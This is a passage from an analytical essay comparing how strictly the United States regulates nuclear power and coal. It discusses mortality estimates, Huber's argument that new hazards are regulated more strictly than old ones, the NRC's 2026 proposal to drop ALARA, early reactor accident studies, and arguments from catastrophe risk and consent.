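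The two researchers also rejected the assumption that a dose spread over years does as much damage as the same dose received at once. They believed it probably exaggerated the risk greatly. (The modern figure of 5 percent per sievert has already been halved for this reason.) Even so, they considered radiation probably better understood than any other environmental hazard. They saw no good evidence at the time that either sulphur dioxide or particles did harm on their own.

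The evidence on particles has improved greatly since the 1970s, when it rested partly on disasters such as the London smog of 1952. Henneman and colleagues analysed 32.5 million deaths, using the concentrations that Americans were actually breathing. They still had to extend the line relating exposure to deaths down to zero, and they concede that its shape may not hold at every level of exposure. But the extension is short. The average exposure to coal particles in 1999 was 2.34 micrograms per cubic metre and the highest was 8.8, whereas researchers had to extrapolate from the radiation data across a factor of hundreds.

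Cause and effect are harder to establish for particles than for radiation. People who live downwind of coal plants may differ from others in income, smoking or medical care, and no study can adjust for everything. Henneman and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor could explain their result if it were linked to both coal particles and death rates by a ratio of about 1.125. That is a fairly weak link, so the test offers only modest reassurance.

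Their other check is more convincing because it followed changes within each postal district over time, which removes any fixed difference between places. They found that death rates fell more where coal particles fell more. Fan and Wang (2020), in *The impact of PM2.5 on mortality in older adults*, used coal plant closures as a natural experiment for a similar reason. They thought there was still limited evidence that low concentrations of PM2.5 cause deaths among older people.

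These doubts affect the size of the gap between the two fuels more than their ranking. If harm rises in a straight line from zero for both radiation and particles, nuclear power causes at most about 0.6 deaths per TWh and European coal about 25. If both have a safe level, nearly all of the projected cancers from Chernobyl disappear, along with some of the deaths from coal. Nuclear power could be deadlier than coal only if low doses of radiation kill and the particle levels around coal plants do not. Even then, by Gotchy's figures, accidents in coal mines and on the railways would kill about 0.2 people per TWh, so nuclear power would be deadlier only on the higher estimates for Chernobyl.

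## The view that nuclear power was regulated strictly because it was new

Coal plants would have faced stricter rules than nuclear plants if American regulators had matched their rules to the number of deaths. Peter Huber, an engineer and lawyer who was then a clerk at the Supreme Court, offered an explanation in two 1983 articles. He argued that the law treats new hazards more strictly than old ones, whatever their size, and so often keeps out a safer product while protecting the more dangerous one already in use. He worked through the statutes in "The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation", in the *Virginia Law Review*, and made the argument more briefly in "Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation".

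### How the two kinds of regulation work

Huber wrote that Congress usually sets standards for familiar dangers, such as cars and burning coal, and screens unfamiliar ones, such as aircraft and nuclear reactors. The same division exists within single agencies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) screens new food additives but leaves alone a group of substances that were already familiar when it polled scientists in the late 1950s.

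The choice of procedure determines who loses when nobody knows how dangerous something is. Huber's main example was a 1980 Supreme Court case about benzene, a chemical that causes cancer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had wanted employers to prove that workplace exposure to carcinogens was safe, but the Court ruled that OSHA had to show that its benzene standard would reduce a "significant risk". By contrast, an agency that screens can refuse a product simply because the applicant has not proved it safe, as the FDA can with an additive and the NRC with a reactor. In Huber's account, the many products that are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous therefore stay on the market if they are old and off it if they are new.

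Screening also makes the applicant pay for the evidence of safety. Huber imagined a harmless pesticide that would earn its maker $19 million but need $20 million of tests, so nobody would submit it for review. He thought screening also pushed companies towards very large plants, since licensing one 1,000-megawatt reactor costs less than licensing two 500-megawatt reactors.

Delay hurts a company that is waiting for a licence, because it earns nothing from its investment in the meantime and its patents may run out. But a company facing a new standard benefits from delay, because it saves the cost of complying, and good lawyers can prolong the process for years.

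The last difference is how the law treats cost. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limit on cotton dust. The law required the limit to be "feasible", which the Court took to mean that its cost must not threaten the textile industry as a whole. OSHA estimated that 15 percent of textile workers would still have byssinosis, a lung disease, under the new limit. Huber contrasted this with the NRC, which was withholding a licence from the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The NRC did not have to consider the cost of doing so, and Huber suspected that the law might even forbid the NRC to consider it.

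Most of this matches the rules for coal and nuclear plants, but Huber's point about cost fits less well. For routine releases, Appendix I took cost into account more explicitly than EPA's air quality standards did. His point holds better for reactor accidents, where regulators had to ensure "adequate protection" before considering cost.

### Why Congress would favour old hazards

Some people thought Congress applied this double standard because it knew less about new hazards, but Huber replied that regulators lacked good information even about old ones such as asbestos and wood fires. He found more merit in the economist Robert Crandall's suggestion that politicians from the older industrial states were protecting their factories from competition in the South and West.

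His own explanation was that Congress believes it is cheaper to keep out a new risk than to reduce an old one. Cleaning up an old industry has a visible cost, and the owners and customers object. When a new product is kept out, only its potential benefits are lost. Companies soon learn to invest elsewhere, and consumers never find out what they missed. On this view, a tighter limit on coal smoke would anger utilities and their customers. A reactor that was never built would have no customers to complain, and people killed by smoke from the coal plant built in its place would not know they had lost anything.

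He also thought that strict rules led to stricter ones. People who see strict rules infer that the product must be especially dangerous, so they demand tougher rules, which then seem to confirm the danger.

Huber briefly dismissed the idea that lawmakers respond differently to rare catastrophes, arguing that old technologies cause catastrophes as often as new ones. The Banqiao dam failure supports his point about the hazards. But to rule out fear of catastrophe as a motive, he would have had to show that Congress regulated old hazards of that kind, such as dams, as loosely as coal smoke. *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers* makes no such comparison. Huber also inferred Congress's beliefs from the pattern of its laws, without citing votes or hearings. Clayton Gillette and James Krier, who replied to him in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, thought the public had better reasons to fear technologies that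 could cause catastrophes than he allowed.

His best evidence is cases where the hazards differ only in age. Under the Clean Air Act, a new coal plant faced tighter limits than an old one burning the same coal, and fear of a catastrophe can't explain that. The Manhattan Institute's *Who Will Protect Us from Our Protectors?* makes a similar point about genetic engineering, which dozens of agencies regulated even though, according to the essay, it achieved identical results more cheaply and precisely. The essay attributes this to "a bias against the new". Nuclear power is a harder case because a reactor differs from a coal plant in much more than age.

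### One agency for all electric power

Huber based his remedy on his view that most new products replace something. Under most of the laws he described, an agency could not compare a new product with the one it would replace. The FDA could approve the sweetener aspartame only if it found it safe in its own right, and showing that it was safer than saccharin would not have been enough. The United States had banned another sweetener, cyclamate, and kept saccharin, while Canada had done the reverse, so one of the two countries was using the more dangerous product.

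He therefore wanted one agency to regulate all products that compete for the same use. An "Electric Power Safety Administration" would have judged coal plants and reactors by roughly the same criteria, with the risk from existing plants as the benchmark. He preferred this to a general cost-benefit requirement, because under screening the applicant would have to prove that the benefits were large enough.

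In Gotchy's 1977 estimates, reactor accidents would have had to be about 360 times as deadly as he assumed for nuclear power's death toll to reach even his lowest figure for coal. An agency that compared the two death tolls would have had little reason to refuse a reactor that was going to replace a coal plant.

Huber expected critics to reply that nobody can measure such risks, or that a rare disaster and a steady toll are too different to compare. He called the first objection "intellectual rubbish", because an agency can't rationally control a risk it can't measure. In response to the second, he feared that an agency that treated every kind of harm separately would become paralysed and leave the old hazards in place.

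The first reply overlooks that regulators can measure one risk well and another badly. Gotchy had accident statistics for coal trains but only a model for reactor accidents. A single agency would have faced the same uncertainty, but would have had to say how much weight to give it.

Congress never created the agency Huber proposed. The NRC came closest to his idea in its 1986 safety goals, which included a comparison with competing technologies, but it never turned that comparison into a limit.

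### The EPA test as a model for the NRC

Danish and colleagues (2024) similarly criticize the NRC's treatment of advanced reactors. Congress had told the agency to rely more on estimates of risk, to set required results instead of specifying equipment, and to write rules that suit any type of reactor. In their view, the NRC instead "doubled down" on its old methods, which don't account for the benefits of the new designs. They believe the agency could relax its rules substantially and still leave the public an ample margin of safety.

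Their model is EPA's two-step test for hazardous air pollutants. The first step has a presumptive limit of 1 in 10,000, and the second has a goal of 1 in a million. A factory that gave its nearest neighbour a risk of 1 in 20,000 would normally pass the first step. In the second step, EPA could still require a filter, or it could decide that the filter would cost too much for the little it would achieve.

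The same test applies to routine radiation. The NRC (1996) estimated the lifetime risk from its public limit of 100 millirem a year at 3.5 in 1,000, and Sadowitz and Graham, in *Permitted Residual Cancer Risks*, estimated it at about 3 in 1,000. The NRC's figure is 35 times the 1 in 10,000 that EPA ordinarily accepts in its first step. By the same conversion, a risk of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to slightly less than 3 millirem a year, and 1 in a million to about 0.03.

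For routine releases, EPA's test is stricter than the NRC's dose limit and somewhat stricter than the Appendix I guide of 5 millirem for airborne releases. The case against the NRC therefore rests mainly on accidents and on its detailed rules. EPA's test is a poor guide to accidents because it measures individuals' cancer risk from pollution that a plant emits all the time. It leaves out deaths from evacuation, which made up nearly all of the toll at Fukushima.

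### Executive Order 14300 and the end of ALARA

The view that nuclear regulation is too cautious became federal policy on 23 May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations. He set a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. He also told the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model (LNT) and the ALARA duty, and to consider "determinate" limits (fixed doses with no duty to go lower). According to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang 2026), the order described LNT and ALARA as lacking a "sound scientific basis". The order also criticized them for making plants protect people from doses below natural background levels.

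The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors and those that contractors build in its pilot programme, acted first. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the department removed ALARA in January 2026 without directly replacing it. Zhang reports that the department rewrote its rules in 2025 without a public rulemaking.

The NRC's own proposal, released on 1 July 2026, kept the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. The agency found that no alternative had enough scientific support, and that the evidence did not justify setting a dose below which radiation would not cause cancer. It cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the annual limit of 5 rem for workers. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), two large ongoing studies of radiation workers also support a linear relationship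 between dose and some cancers, even at low doses.

The NRC decided to drop ALARA. It had refused in 2021, when it rejected three petitions against LNT and explained that ALARA required only reasonable measures. In the new proposal, the NRC stands by that description but argues that in practice people have come to expect any available reduction in dose, however small. As evidence, it reports that licensees generally spend much more to avoid a rem of exposure than its own guidance recommends. It adds that this caution may cause "more societal harm" than the radiation, because it discourages the use of nuclear power. Huber made essentially the same argument in 1983.

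The spending figures suggest that many licensees go beyond what the NRC considers reasonable, but ALARA may not be the only reason. Work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive, so a plant may also reduce doses to save money.

The duty to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) is also weak evidence for a bias against new technology. It has applied for decades to hospitals and universities as well as reactors, and it follows from the belief that every dose carries some risk. Regulators would have had the same reason to adopt it for an old source of radiation.

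### Which limits would change

The NRC would replace ALARA with a "graded approach to dose management", in which a licensee has to do more as doses get closer to the limit. Its examples for workers are existing rules that require employers to train anyone likely to receive more than 100 millirem a year and to monitor the individual doses of anyone likely to receive more than 500.

A licensee could ignore projected doses to the public below 25 millirem a year. At or above that level, it would compare the cost of further protection with the dose avoided. The NRC suggests $5,200 per person-rem, in 2014 dollars, as a reasonable value. A shield that spared the public 4 person-rem would then be worth installing if it cost less than $20,800. The $5,200 figure equals about $10 million for each cancer death avoided, a calculation that uses the NRC's assumed risk of 5 in 10,000 per rem and still depends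 on a linear model.

Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*, list the other changes. The main ones are as follows.

| Rule | Current | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's dose | 5 rem a year | 5 rem a year, but up to 10 in one year if the total for that year and the previous four stays within 25 |
| Dose to a member of the public | 100 millirem a year, or up to 500 with NRC approval | 100 millirem a year, with higher limits case by case and no cap at 500 |
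| Short-term dose rate for the public | 2 millirem in any hour | No separate limit |
| Constraint on radioactive releases | 10 millirem a year | 25 millirem a year, or a higher figure below 100 if reductions would cost too much |
| Doses below the limits | As low as reasonably achievable | Graded approach |

The change for reactors could be larger than the table shows. The current constraint of 10 millirem covers air emissions from licensees not subject to the reactor rules. Power reactors follow Appendix I, which sets a guide of 5 millirem to the whole body from airborne releases. The NRC wants to amend Appendix I as well, and if 25 millirem replaces that guide, the figure for reactors will rise fivefold. EPA's separate limit of 25 millirem for the uranium fuel cycle would still apply, so a power plant could make little use of the option to go higher unless EPA changed its rule too.

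The NRC calculates that receiving 10 millirem a year for 70 years would add 3.5 in 10,000 to a person's risk of fatal cancer, and that 25 millirem a year would add 8.7 in 10,000. It considers both increases small compared with the 2,000 in 10,000 Americans who die of cancer anyway. But the larger increase is nearly nine times what EPA ordinarily accepts in the first step of the test that Danish and colleagues recommend. EPA leaves these emissions to the NRC only as long as it finds that the NRC's rules provide an "ample margin of safety".

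Actual doses are usually much lower. EPA studied air emissions from 412 facilities and found that most gave people less than 1 millirem a year and none gave more than 10. If those levels continue, nearly all such facilities would fall below the 25-millirem line and could stop considering whether to reduce their neighbours' doses further.

None of the NRC's changes is in force yet. The public could comment until 31 August 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which tracks the NRC's new rules, lists the final version as planned for 31 December. On 29 September, WBAA's *Indiana will oversee some radioactive materials under new federal agreement* (2026) still described the removal of ALARA as a proposal.

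### The objection and the Commission's answer

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, objects that the proposal is inconsistent. If cancer risk rises with every dose, as the NRC still accepts, any reduction in dose does some good, and licensees should make reasonable reductions. Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, said in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that the rule would let workers and the public receive higher doses "just to save the nuclear industry money". The group blames political pressure for the change. Lyman also told WBAA that states which regulate radioactive materials under agreements with the NRC could not keep stricter rules to protect workers.

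The NRC answers that it is removing ambiguity. "Our radiation dose limits remain unchanged," its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the agency's announcement (NRC, 2026), which describes the limits as well below the levels associated with known health effects. McDermott (2026) reports in *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal* that the agency expects industry practice and the remaining rules to keep doses far below the limits. The industry's trade association agrees.

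Nieh is right about the main annual limits of 5 rem for workers and 100 millirem for the public. He leaves out the higher constraint on releases, the option of allowing a worker 10 rem in a single year, and the higher public limits that the NRC could approve case by case. His claim about health effects is hard to reconcile with the proposal, at least for workers. If any threshold for cancer is no higher than 1 rem, a worker who receives 5 rem in a year is well above it. The claim is easier to defend for the public limit, where any extra cancers would be too few to detect.

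Someone can accept LNT and still decide that a very small risk is not worth the cost of reducing it, so the charge of contradiction is weaker than it looks. ALARA itself allowed for that decision, so Lyman thinks the NRC should have improved ALARA instead of removing it. Katy Huff, a former head of nuclear energy at the Energy Department, told McDermott that she had expected the NRC to clarify what "reasonable" means, though she was open to being convinced that the graded approach would work as well.

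Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, suggested that without ALARA the United States might now have to adopt the international recommendation for workers, an average of 2 rem a year. The NRC kept its limit at 5 rem partly because workers were already receiving less than 2. ALARA helped keep those doses down, so removing it weakens the case for the higher limit.

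The expected savings are small. The NRC estimates that industry would save $9.53 million a year and state and federal regulators a little under $1 million, though it could not quantify every benefit. Even if reactors saved nothing and all the industry savings were spread across the country's more than 18,000 radioactive materials licences, they would come to only about $530 per licence each year. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that the savings could disappear if workers demanded more pay for higher doses. Nieh expects little change at existing plants and more benefit for companies designing small reactors. Even so, the estimate gives little support to the idea that ALARA is a major reason reactors cost billions to build.

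## The view that a possible catastrophe justifies stricter rules

If the only test is deaths per unit of electricity, Huber was right that the law favoured the more dangerous fuel. But a reactor can fail in a way that a coal plant can't. Its core holds about 100 tons of uranium and the radioactive material that builds up as the uranium splits, and one bad failure could spread that material over a region. Analysts call the risk from very rare, very large accidents tail risk. Until such an accident happens, the accident record makes nuclear power look safer than it is. People who defend strict nuclear rules also point out that a reactor's neighbours never agreed to live with the danger.

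### How bad an accident could be

American officials first estimated the consequences of a worst-case nuclear accident in 1957. Congress was considering a law to limit the industry's liability for accidents, and its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted to know how large an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory made the estimates, which the Atomic Energy Commission published as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740.

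Brookhaven assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, enough for 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. According to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter, the plant stood 30 miles upwind of a major city. In the worst case, the reactor suddenly lost its cooling water, and then the emergency cooling and the containment building both failed. The accident would kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. It could contaminate up to 150,000 square miles, nearly the area of California. An article in Time later said these figures had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any critic's argument had.

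In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update. The new estimates were worse because reactors had grown larger. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* puts them at 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage. The AEC did not release the update until 1973, when a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue.

### How likely it was

For the 1957 study, the AEC polled experts, who put the chance of the worst accident at around 1 in a million per reactor per year. The NRC's historian Wellock (2021) writes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the AEC admitted nobody knew the true figure or ever would.

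In the 1960s, the AEC tried to better estimate the odds of a major reactor accident, but little was known about them. Using very limited operating data, a contractor could conclude only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. That limit would allow two accidents a year in a country with 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, which relied partly on judgment, put the odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff concluded that both estimates were useless.

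How much safety spending is justified depends heavily on how likely an accident is. If a $17 billion accident happens once in 500 reactor-years, it costs an average of $34 million per reactor per year, which would justify a lot of safety equipment. If it happens once in 100 million reactor-years, the average cost is $170 per reactor per year.

The operating record was also too short to show how rarely fuel would melt. By 1975, American plants of the usual type had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. If the true rate had been 1 in 100 per reactor per year, there would still have been a 13 percent chance of a record that clean. Confirming a rate of 1 in a million would take millions of reactor-years.

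For a while, regulators thought they did not need to estimate the probability of a disaster, because they counted on the containment building to hold whatever escaped from the core. In 1966, while reviewing two large new plants, the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers recognised that a molten core might break through the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote that from then on nobody could call a disaster impossible, so they had to argue that it was too unlikely to worry about.

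Wellock reports that General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when it should at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. They allowed for a single cause disabling several backups at once, such as the manufacturing defect that had knocked out the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. When estimates of the same failure differ by a factor of tens of billions, it is reasonable for a regulator to require physical safeguards, such as a thick wall, in addition to a calculation.

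In 1967, F. R. Farmer tried to make such decisions less arbitrary in Britain by proposing that the acceptable frequency of an accident depend on its size. A regulator who cared only about average harm would allow a release ten times as large to happen one-tenth as often. Farmer believed that people minded one large accident more than many small ones, so his limits required large accidents to be rarer still. For example, if the permitted frequency falls with the 1.5th power of the release, a release 100 times as large has to be 1,000 times as rare.

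### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the size and probability of accidents. Its leaders hoped the result would overshadow WASH-740, and one commissioner, James Ramey, joked that he was against the study if it showed a single death.

About 60 people worked on the study for three years. They drew event trees, which start with a problem such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works or fails. They also drew fault trees, which start with a system's failure and trace it back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails 1 time in 100, the two together melt the core once in 100,000 years, provided that nothing, such as a fire, causes both failures.

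The final *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Most melts would kill nobody, and an accident that killed many people soon afterwards was far less likely.

| Early deaths | Chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
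| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300, the worst case | About 1 in 1 billion |

The largest accident might force people to leave 290 square miles and cause $14 billion of damage. The summary compared these risks with others that Americans lived with, and calculated that 100 reactors had a 1 in a million chance of killing 1,000 people in a given year, the same as a meteor striking a populated area. It also said that its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, and its nuclear death tolls by a factor of four.

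Few readers outside the industry believed the study was that accurate. Critics attacked gaps in the data, mistakes in the calculations and the lack of thorough peer review. They especially objected to comparing well-measured risks, such as plane crashes, with theoretical ones. In 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for part of the study.

Another weakness of the meteor comparison is that it counts only people who die soon after the accident. *Rasmussen and the CANDU Reactor*, published by CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, lists the study's worst case as 45,000 fatal cancers over 50 years in addition to the 3,300 early deaths. According to the summary, its charts left out later deaths because nobody had comparable figures for other kinds of accident. That is a fair reason, but the omission removed most of the deaths from the comparison.

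The study's reputation later recovered, partly because its findings were not the ones the AEC had wanted. The AEC had expected a core melt to be a one-in-a-million event, but Rasmussen's team found it about 50 times as likely. The team also found that the main causes were small leaks, human error and shared faults, while regulators had concentrated on huge pipe breaks. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island supported this finding. WASH-1400's higher estimate therefore justifies some of the earlier caution, though the study also found that a typical melt would do much less harm than WASH-740 had led people to fear.

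### Whether one large accident is worse than many small ones

People who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about whether an accident that kills 10,000 people is worse than 10,000 separate deaths. In *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, Gillette and Krier imagine an official who must accept one of two risks. The first is a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people scattered across the country, and the second is a 1 in 1,200 chance of wiping out a city of 100,000. The second risk has fewer expected deaths, about 83 compared with 100. They think a rational official could still accept the first, because the loss of the city would also destroy a community and the relationships in it.

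Reactor accidents cause losses of this kind even when the radiation kills few people, as at Fukushima. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2019) says that Chernobyl cost the Soviet Union over three times the economic benefit of all its other nuclear plants from 1954 to 1990. After an accident, a government has to house evacuees, treat the injured and test food over a wide area, all at once. In WASH-1400's largest accident, inspectors would have to check milk and other produce across about 14,500 square miles for a month or two. Hospitals treat the victims of coal smoke, by contrast, a few at a time, usually without knowing what made them ill.

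A large accident also damages trust in plants that had nothing to do with it. Vanderheiden (2011) observes in *Confronting risks* that Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima turned much of the world against nuclear power. If a country responds by closing safe reactors and burning coal instead, the deaths from coal smoke are also a consequence of the accident.

The standard objection is that a death should count the same whether or not it happens in a catastrophe. Gillette and Krier were responding to Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser, who compared two pesticides. Pesticide A causes 10 cancers a year. Pesticide B has a 5 percent chance of causing 100 a year and a 95 percent chance of causing none, which averages 5. Anyone exposed would be safer with B, so it seems perverse for a government to protect the public by choosing A.

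Gillette and Krier reply that it can be sensible to avoid the decision one might regret most, which here is choosing B. Choosing A causes 10 needless cancers a year if B would have been harmless, while choosing B causes 90 more cancers a year than A would have if B turns out to be harmful.

But that rule ignores probability. It would still require choosing A even if B had only a one-in-a-billion chance of doing harm. The economist John Harsanyi made a similar complaint about judging every choice by its worst outcome. In Vanderheiden's retelling, a New Yorker who did this would turn down a much better job in Chicago because the plane might crash.

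Nichols and Zeckhauser have the better argument about deaths. The evacuated towns, ruined farms and lost trust are real losses, but a regulator can count them separately without treating each death as worse. Gillette and Krier's comparison with insurance is more persuasive. People pay more for insurance than they lose on average because they want to avoid ruin, and a society may reasonably do the same. The argument is stronger for a small country, which one accident could bankrupt, than for the United States.

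Giving extra weight to large accidents could make nuclear power rank worse than coal, but only if the weight is heavy. Suppose an accident counts as its death toll raised to the power of 1.5, so that one accident killing 10,000 people is as bad as a million separate deaths. If Chernobyl killed 4,000 people, European coal is still more than six times as bad as nuclear power per unit of electricity. If it killed 16,000, the two are about equal, and if it killed 60,000, nuclear power is about six times as bad as coal.

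Even this probably gives rare catastrophes too much weight. Nearly all of the deaths in the higher estimates for Chernobyl are projected cancers, which are as scattered and hard to identify as deaths from coal smoke. So the main argument for treating a reactor accident as worse than its death toll is that it displaces people and leaves land evacuated.

The risk of a catastrophe is a reason for some nuclear rules but not others. Containment buildings, backup cooling and distance from cities make a disaster less likely or less harmful. Limits on routine releases do neither, because a plant that exposes its neighbours to 10 millirem a year instead of 5 is no more likely to melt down.

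### The limit on accident liability

Private insurers had their own money at stake when they judged the risk of a catastrophe, and in 1957 they were willing to cover a reactor for only $60 million. The Price-Anderson Act of that year added $500 million in federal coverage and capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million, which was 8 percent of the damage in WASH-740's worst case. Congress has since raised the limit to about $16 billion, most of which reactor owners have promised to pay jointly after an accident.

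The liability cap is good evidence that insurers would not cover the losses from a nuclear catastrophe, but weaker evidence that the risk of one was large. Insurers set prices from past losses, and in 1957 they had none to use for nuclear power, so their refusal may have reflected a lack of data as much as real danger.

Coal companies never needed such a cap because courts made them pay for very little of the harm they caused, and insurance covers only what companies have to pay. A woman whose husband died of heart disease, for example, could not prove which chimney in which state was responsible, so the owners faced few claims.

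The liability limit does support strict rules in another way, because a company has little reason to prevent losses it will never have to pay for. Gillette and Krier, who generally defend the courts, accept that regulation may work better than lawsuits when a company can't pay for all the harm it might do. If a reactor's owner would pay only a small part of the cost of a disaster, someone else has to require safeguards such as a containment building.

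### Why companies and agencies may allow too much risk

Huber wanted courts to leave these decisions to expert agencies. Gillette and Krier answered that both companies and agencies tend to allow too much public risk, which is lawyers' term for the risk from large, complex technologies that individuals can't control.

The argument for this view begins with managers' incentives. A manager might have to choose between earning an almost certain $1 million and removing a 1 percent chance of a $100 million loss. The two are worth about the same on average, but the profit is the only one she can show her employer. If the harm would appear only decades later, she will have left by then.

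Agencies feel pressure mostly from the companies they regulate, which are few and well organised, have a lot of money at stake, and supply much of the information. The possible victims are numerous and scattered, and each faces only a small or distant risk, so few will pay for a lobbyist. According to Gillette and Krier, even an agency that resisted this pressure would allow more risk than the public wants, because its experts would count only deaths and illness.

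The AEC's early history fits this account. The agency had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. *Controlling the Atom*, a history by Mazuzan and J. Samuel Walker, describes the agency's constant effort to protect the public without rules that would hold back the industry's growth. Babcock's *A Risky Business* finds the same weakness in offshore drilling, where companies and regulators rated the risk of an accident as very low even though serious blowouts were not rare. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil.

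The argument fits the NRC less well. Gillette and Krier acknowledge an exception. An official who licenses new drugs may be too strict, because the public blames her for side effects but never hears about patients who died waiting. The NRC licenses reactors, so its officials face the same incentive. Gillette and Krier expected industry pressure to weaken such strictness over time, but the government did not propose a broad loosening of the radiation rules until more than four decades after Three Mile Island. Their account of scattered victims, delayed harm and a well-organised industry describes coal smoke much better.

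### Chosen risks and imposed risks

The argument from consent draws heavily on the work of Chauncey Starr, who wanted to reassure people about nuclear power. He thought that nuclear experts' excessive caution had produced a generation of "nuclear hypochondriacs". In 1969 Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked how safe a technology had to be. He compared the death rates and benefits of activities that people already accepted, assuming that society had reached a reasonable balance by trial and error. He concluded that people accept risks roughly 1,000 times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when someone else imposes them.

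Starr also calculated that nuclear power was safer than almost any other technology. But his ratio became an argument for strict rules, because people do not choose the risk from a reactor the way skiers choose the risk of skiing.

The ratio is too unreliable to support strong conclusions. Psychologists led by Paul Slovic later suggested that people's apparent dislike of imposed risks might mostly be a dislike of the unfairness or potential for catastrophe that tends to come with them. Gillette and Krier add that the line between chosen and imposed risks is blurred. An unskilled worker who takes a dangerous job for slightly higher pay has chosen the risk only in a narrow sense. Starr also assumed that people approve of whatever risks they put up with. By that reasoning, Americans approved of the deaths from coal smoke, although hardly any knew how many there were.

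Gillette and Krier make a better case for the public's view without relying on Starr's ratio. They argue that ordinary people include things in "risk" that experts leave out, and that they have a sensible reason for each. People who face a danger they didn't choose depend on someone else's competence. When harm takes decades to appear, voters can't punish the officials who allowed it. When harm is permanent, nobody can learn from the mistake in time to correct it. People also resent a death that someone caused, such as one from a broken dam, more than a death from natural causes. On this view, experts and the public disagree about values as well as facts, and expertise doesn't give experts the authority to decide which values are right.

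The philosopher Shrader-Frechette (1991) develops this into a theory in *Risk and Rationality*. She rejects the relativist idea that no view of a risk is better than any other. She also rejects what she calls the "naive positivism" of Starr and his colleague Christopher Whipple, who thought experts could judge different risks objectively by a single rule, such as ignoring any risk below a certain probability. She argues that experts make value judgments at every stage of a risk assessment, including when they choose which hazards to study and how to estimate them, so their "actual risk" is partly subjective, like the public's "perceived risk". She wants procedures that are both scientific and democratic, and she thinks laypeople are often more rational about imposed risks than officials recognise.

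This is a good reply to anyone who calls the public irrational merely for caring about more than the death toll. But it does not show that the public is right about reactors, because a person can care about consent and fairness and still be badly mistaken about how much radiation a plant releases.

Consent is also a weak reason to treat reactors more strictly than coal plants, because nobody consents to coal smoke either, and it reaches people who may never have used the plant's electricity. Vanderheiden, writing mainly about climate change, describes fossil fuels and nuclear power as a choice between two imposed risks. Fossil fuels do likely and widespread harm, while reactors threaten unlikely harm to fewer people, and a country that avoids one of these risks shifts some of the risk to the people exposed to the other. Future generations can't consent either, and they inherit nuclear waste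 from reactors and a warmer climate from fossil fuels. If people have a right not to bear risks they never agreed to, those living near coal plants had as strong a claim to protection as those living near reactors.

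## The view that coal was regulated too little

If people living near coal plants had as good a claim to protection as people living near reactors, one remedy is to tighten the rules on coal and leave the reactor rules alone. On this view, the nuclear rules were about right and the coal rules were too weak. Huber started from the same gap between the two sets of rules but wanted to make reactors easier to license, so pointing out the gap isn't enough to decide which remedy is better.

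Suppose one rule requires companies to spend up to $10 million to prevent a death, and another requires no more than $1 million. Shifting money from the first hazard to the second would save more lives at the same total cost. But an official could make the rules match by loosening the first, tightening the second, or setting both limits at $4 million. The right choice depends on how much it is worth spending to prevent a death. If that amount is $10 million, the first rule is fine and the second is too loose, but if it is $20 million, both are too loose.

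Huber's choice of benchmark partly determined his conclusion. He would have judged new plants against the risk from existing ones, when more than half of American electricity came from coal. Almost any reactor looks safe enough by that standard, but almost every coal plant of the time would have failed if he had used reactors as the benchmark.

Many people think coal was regulated too little, though they usually argue this without mentioning nuclear reactors. Georges Benjamin, who heads the American Public Health Association, credits the federal limits on coal's toxic emissions with saving thousands of lives a year, according to Smart Cities Dive. Lawyers at Earthjustice, an environmental group, have sued to keep those limits tight. The EPA argued for stricter coal rules under Presidents Obama and Biden.

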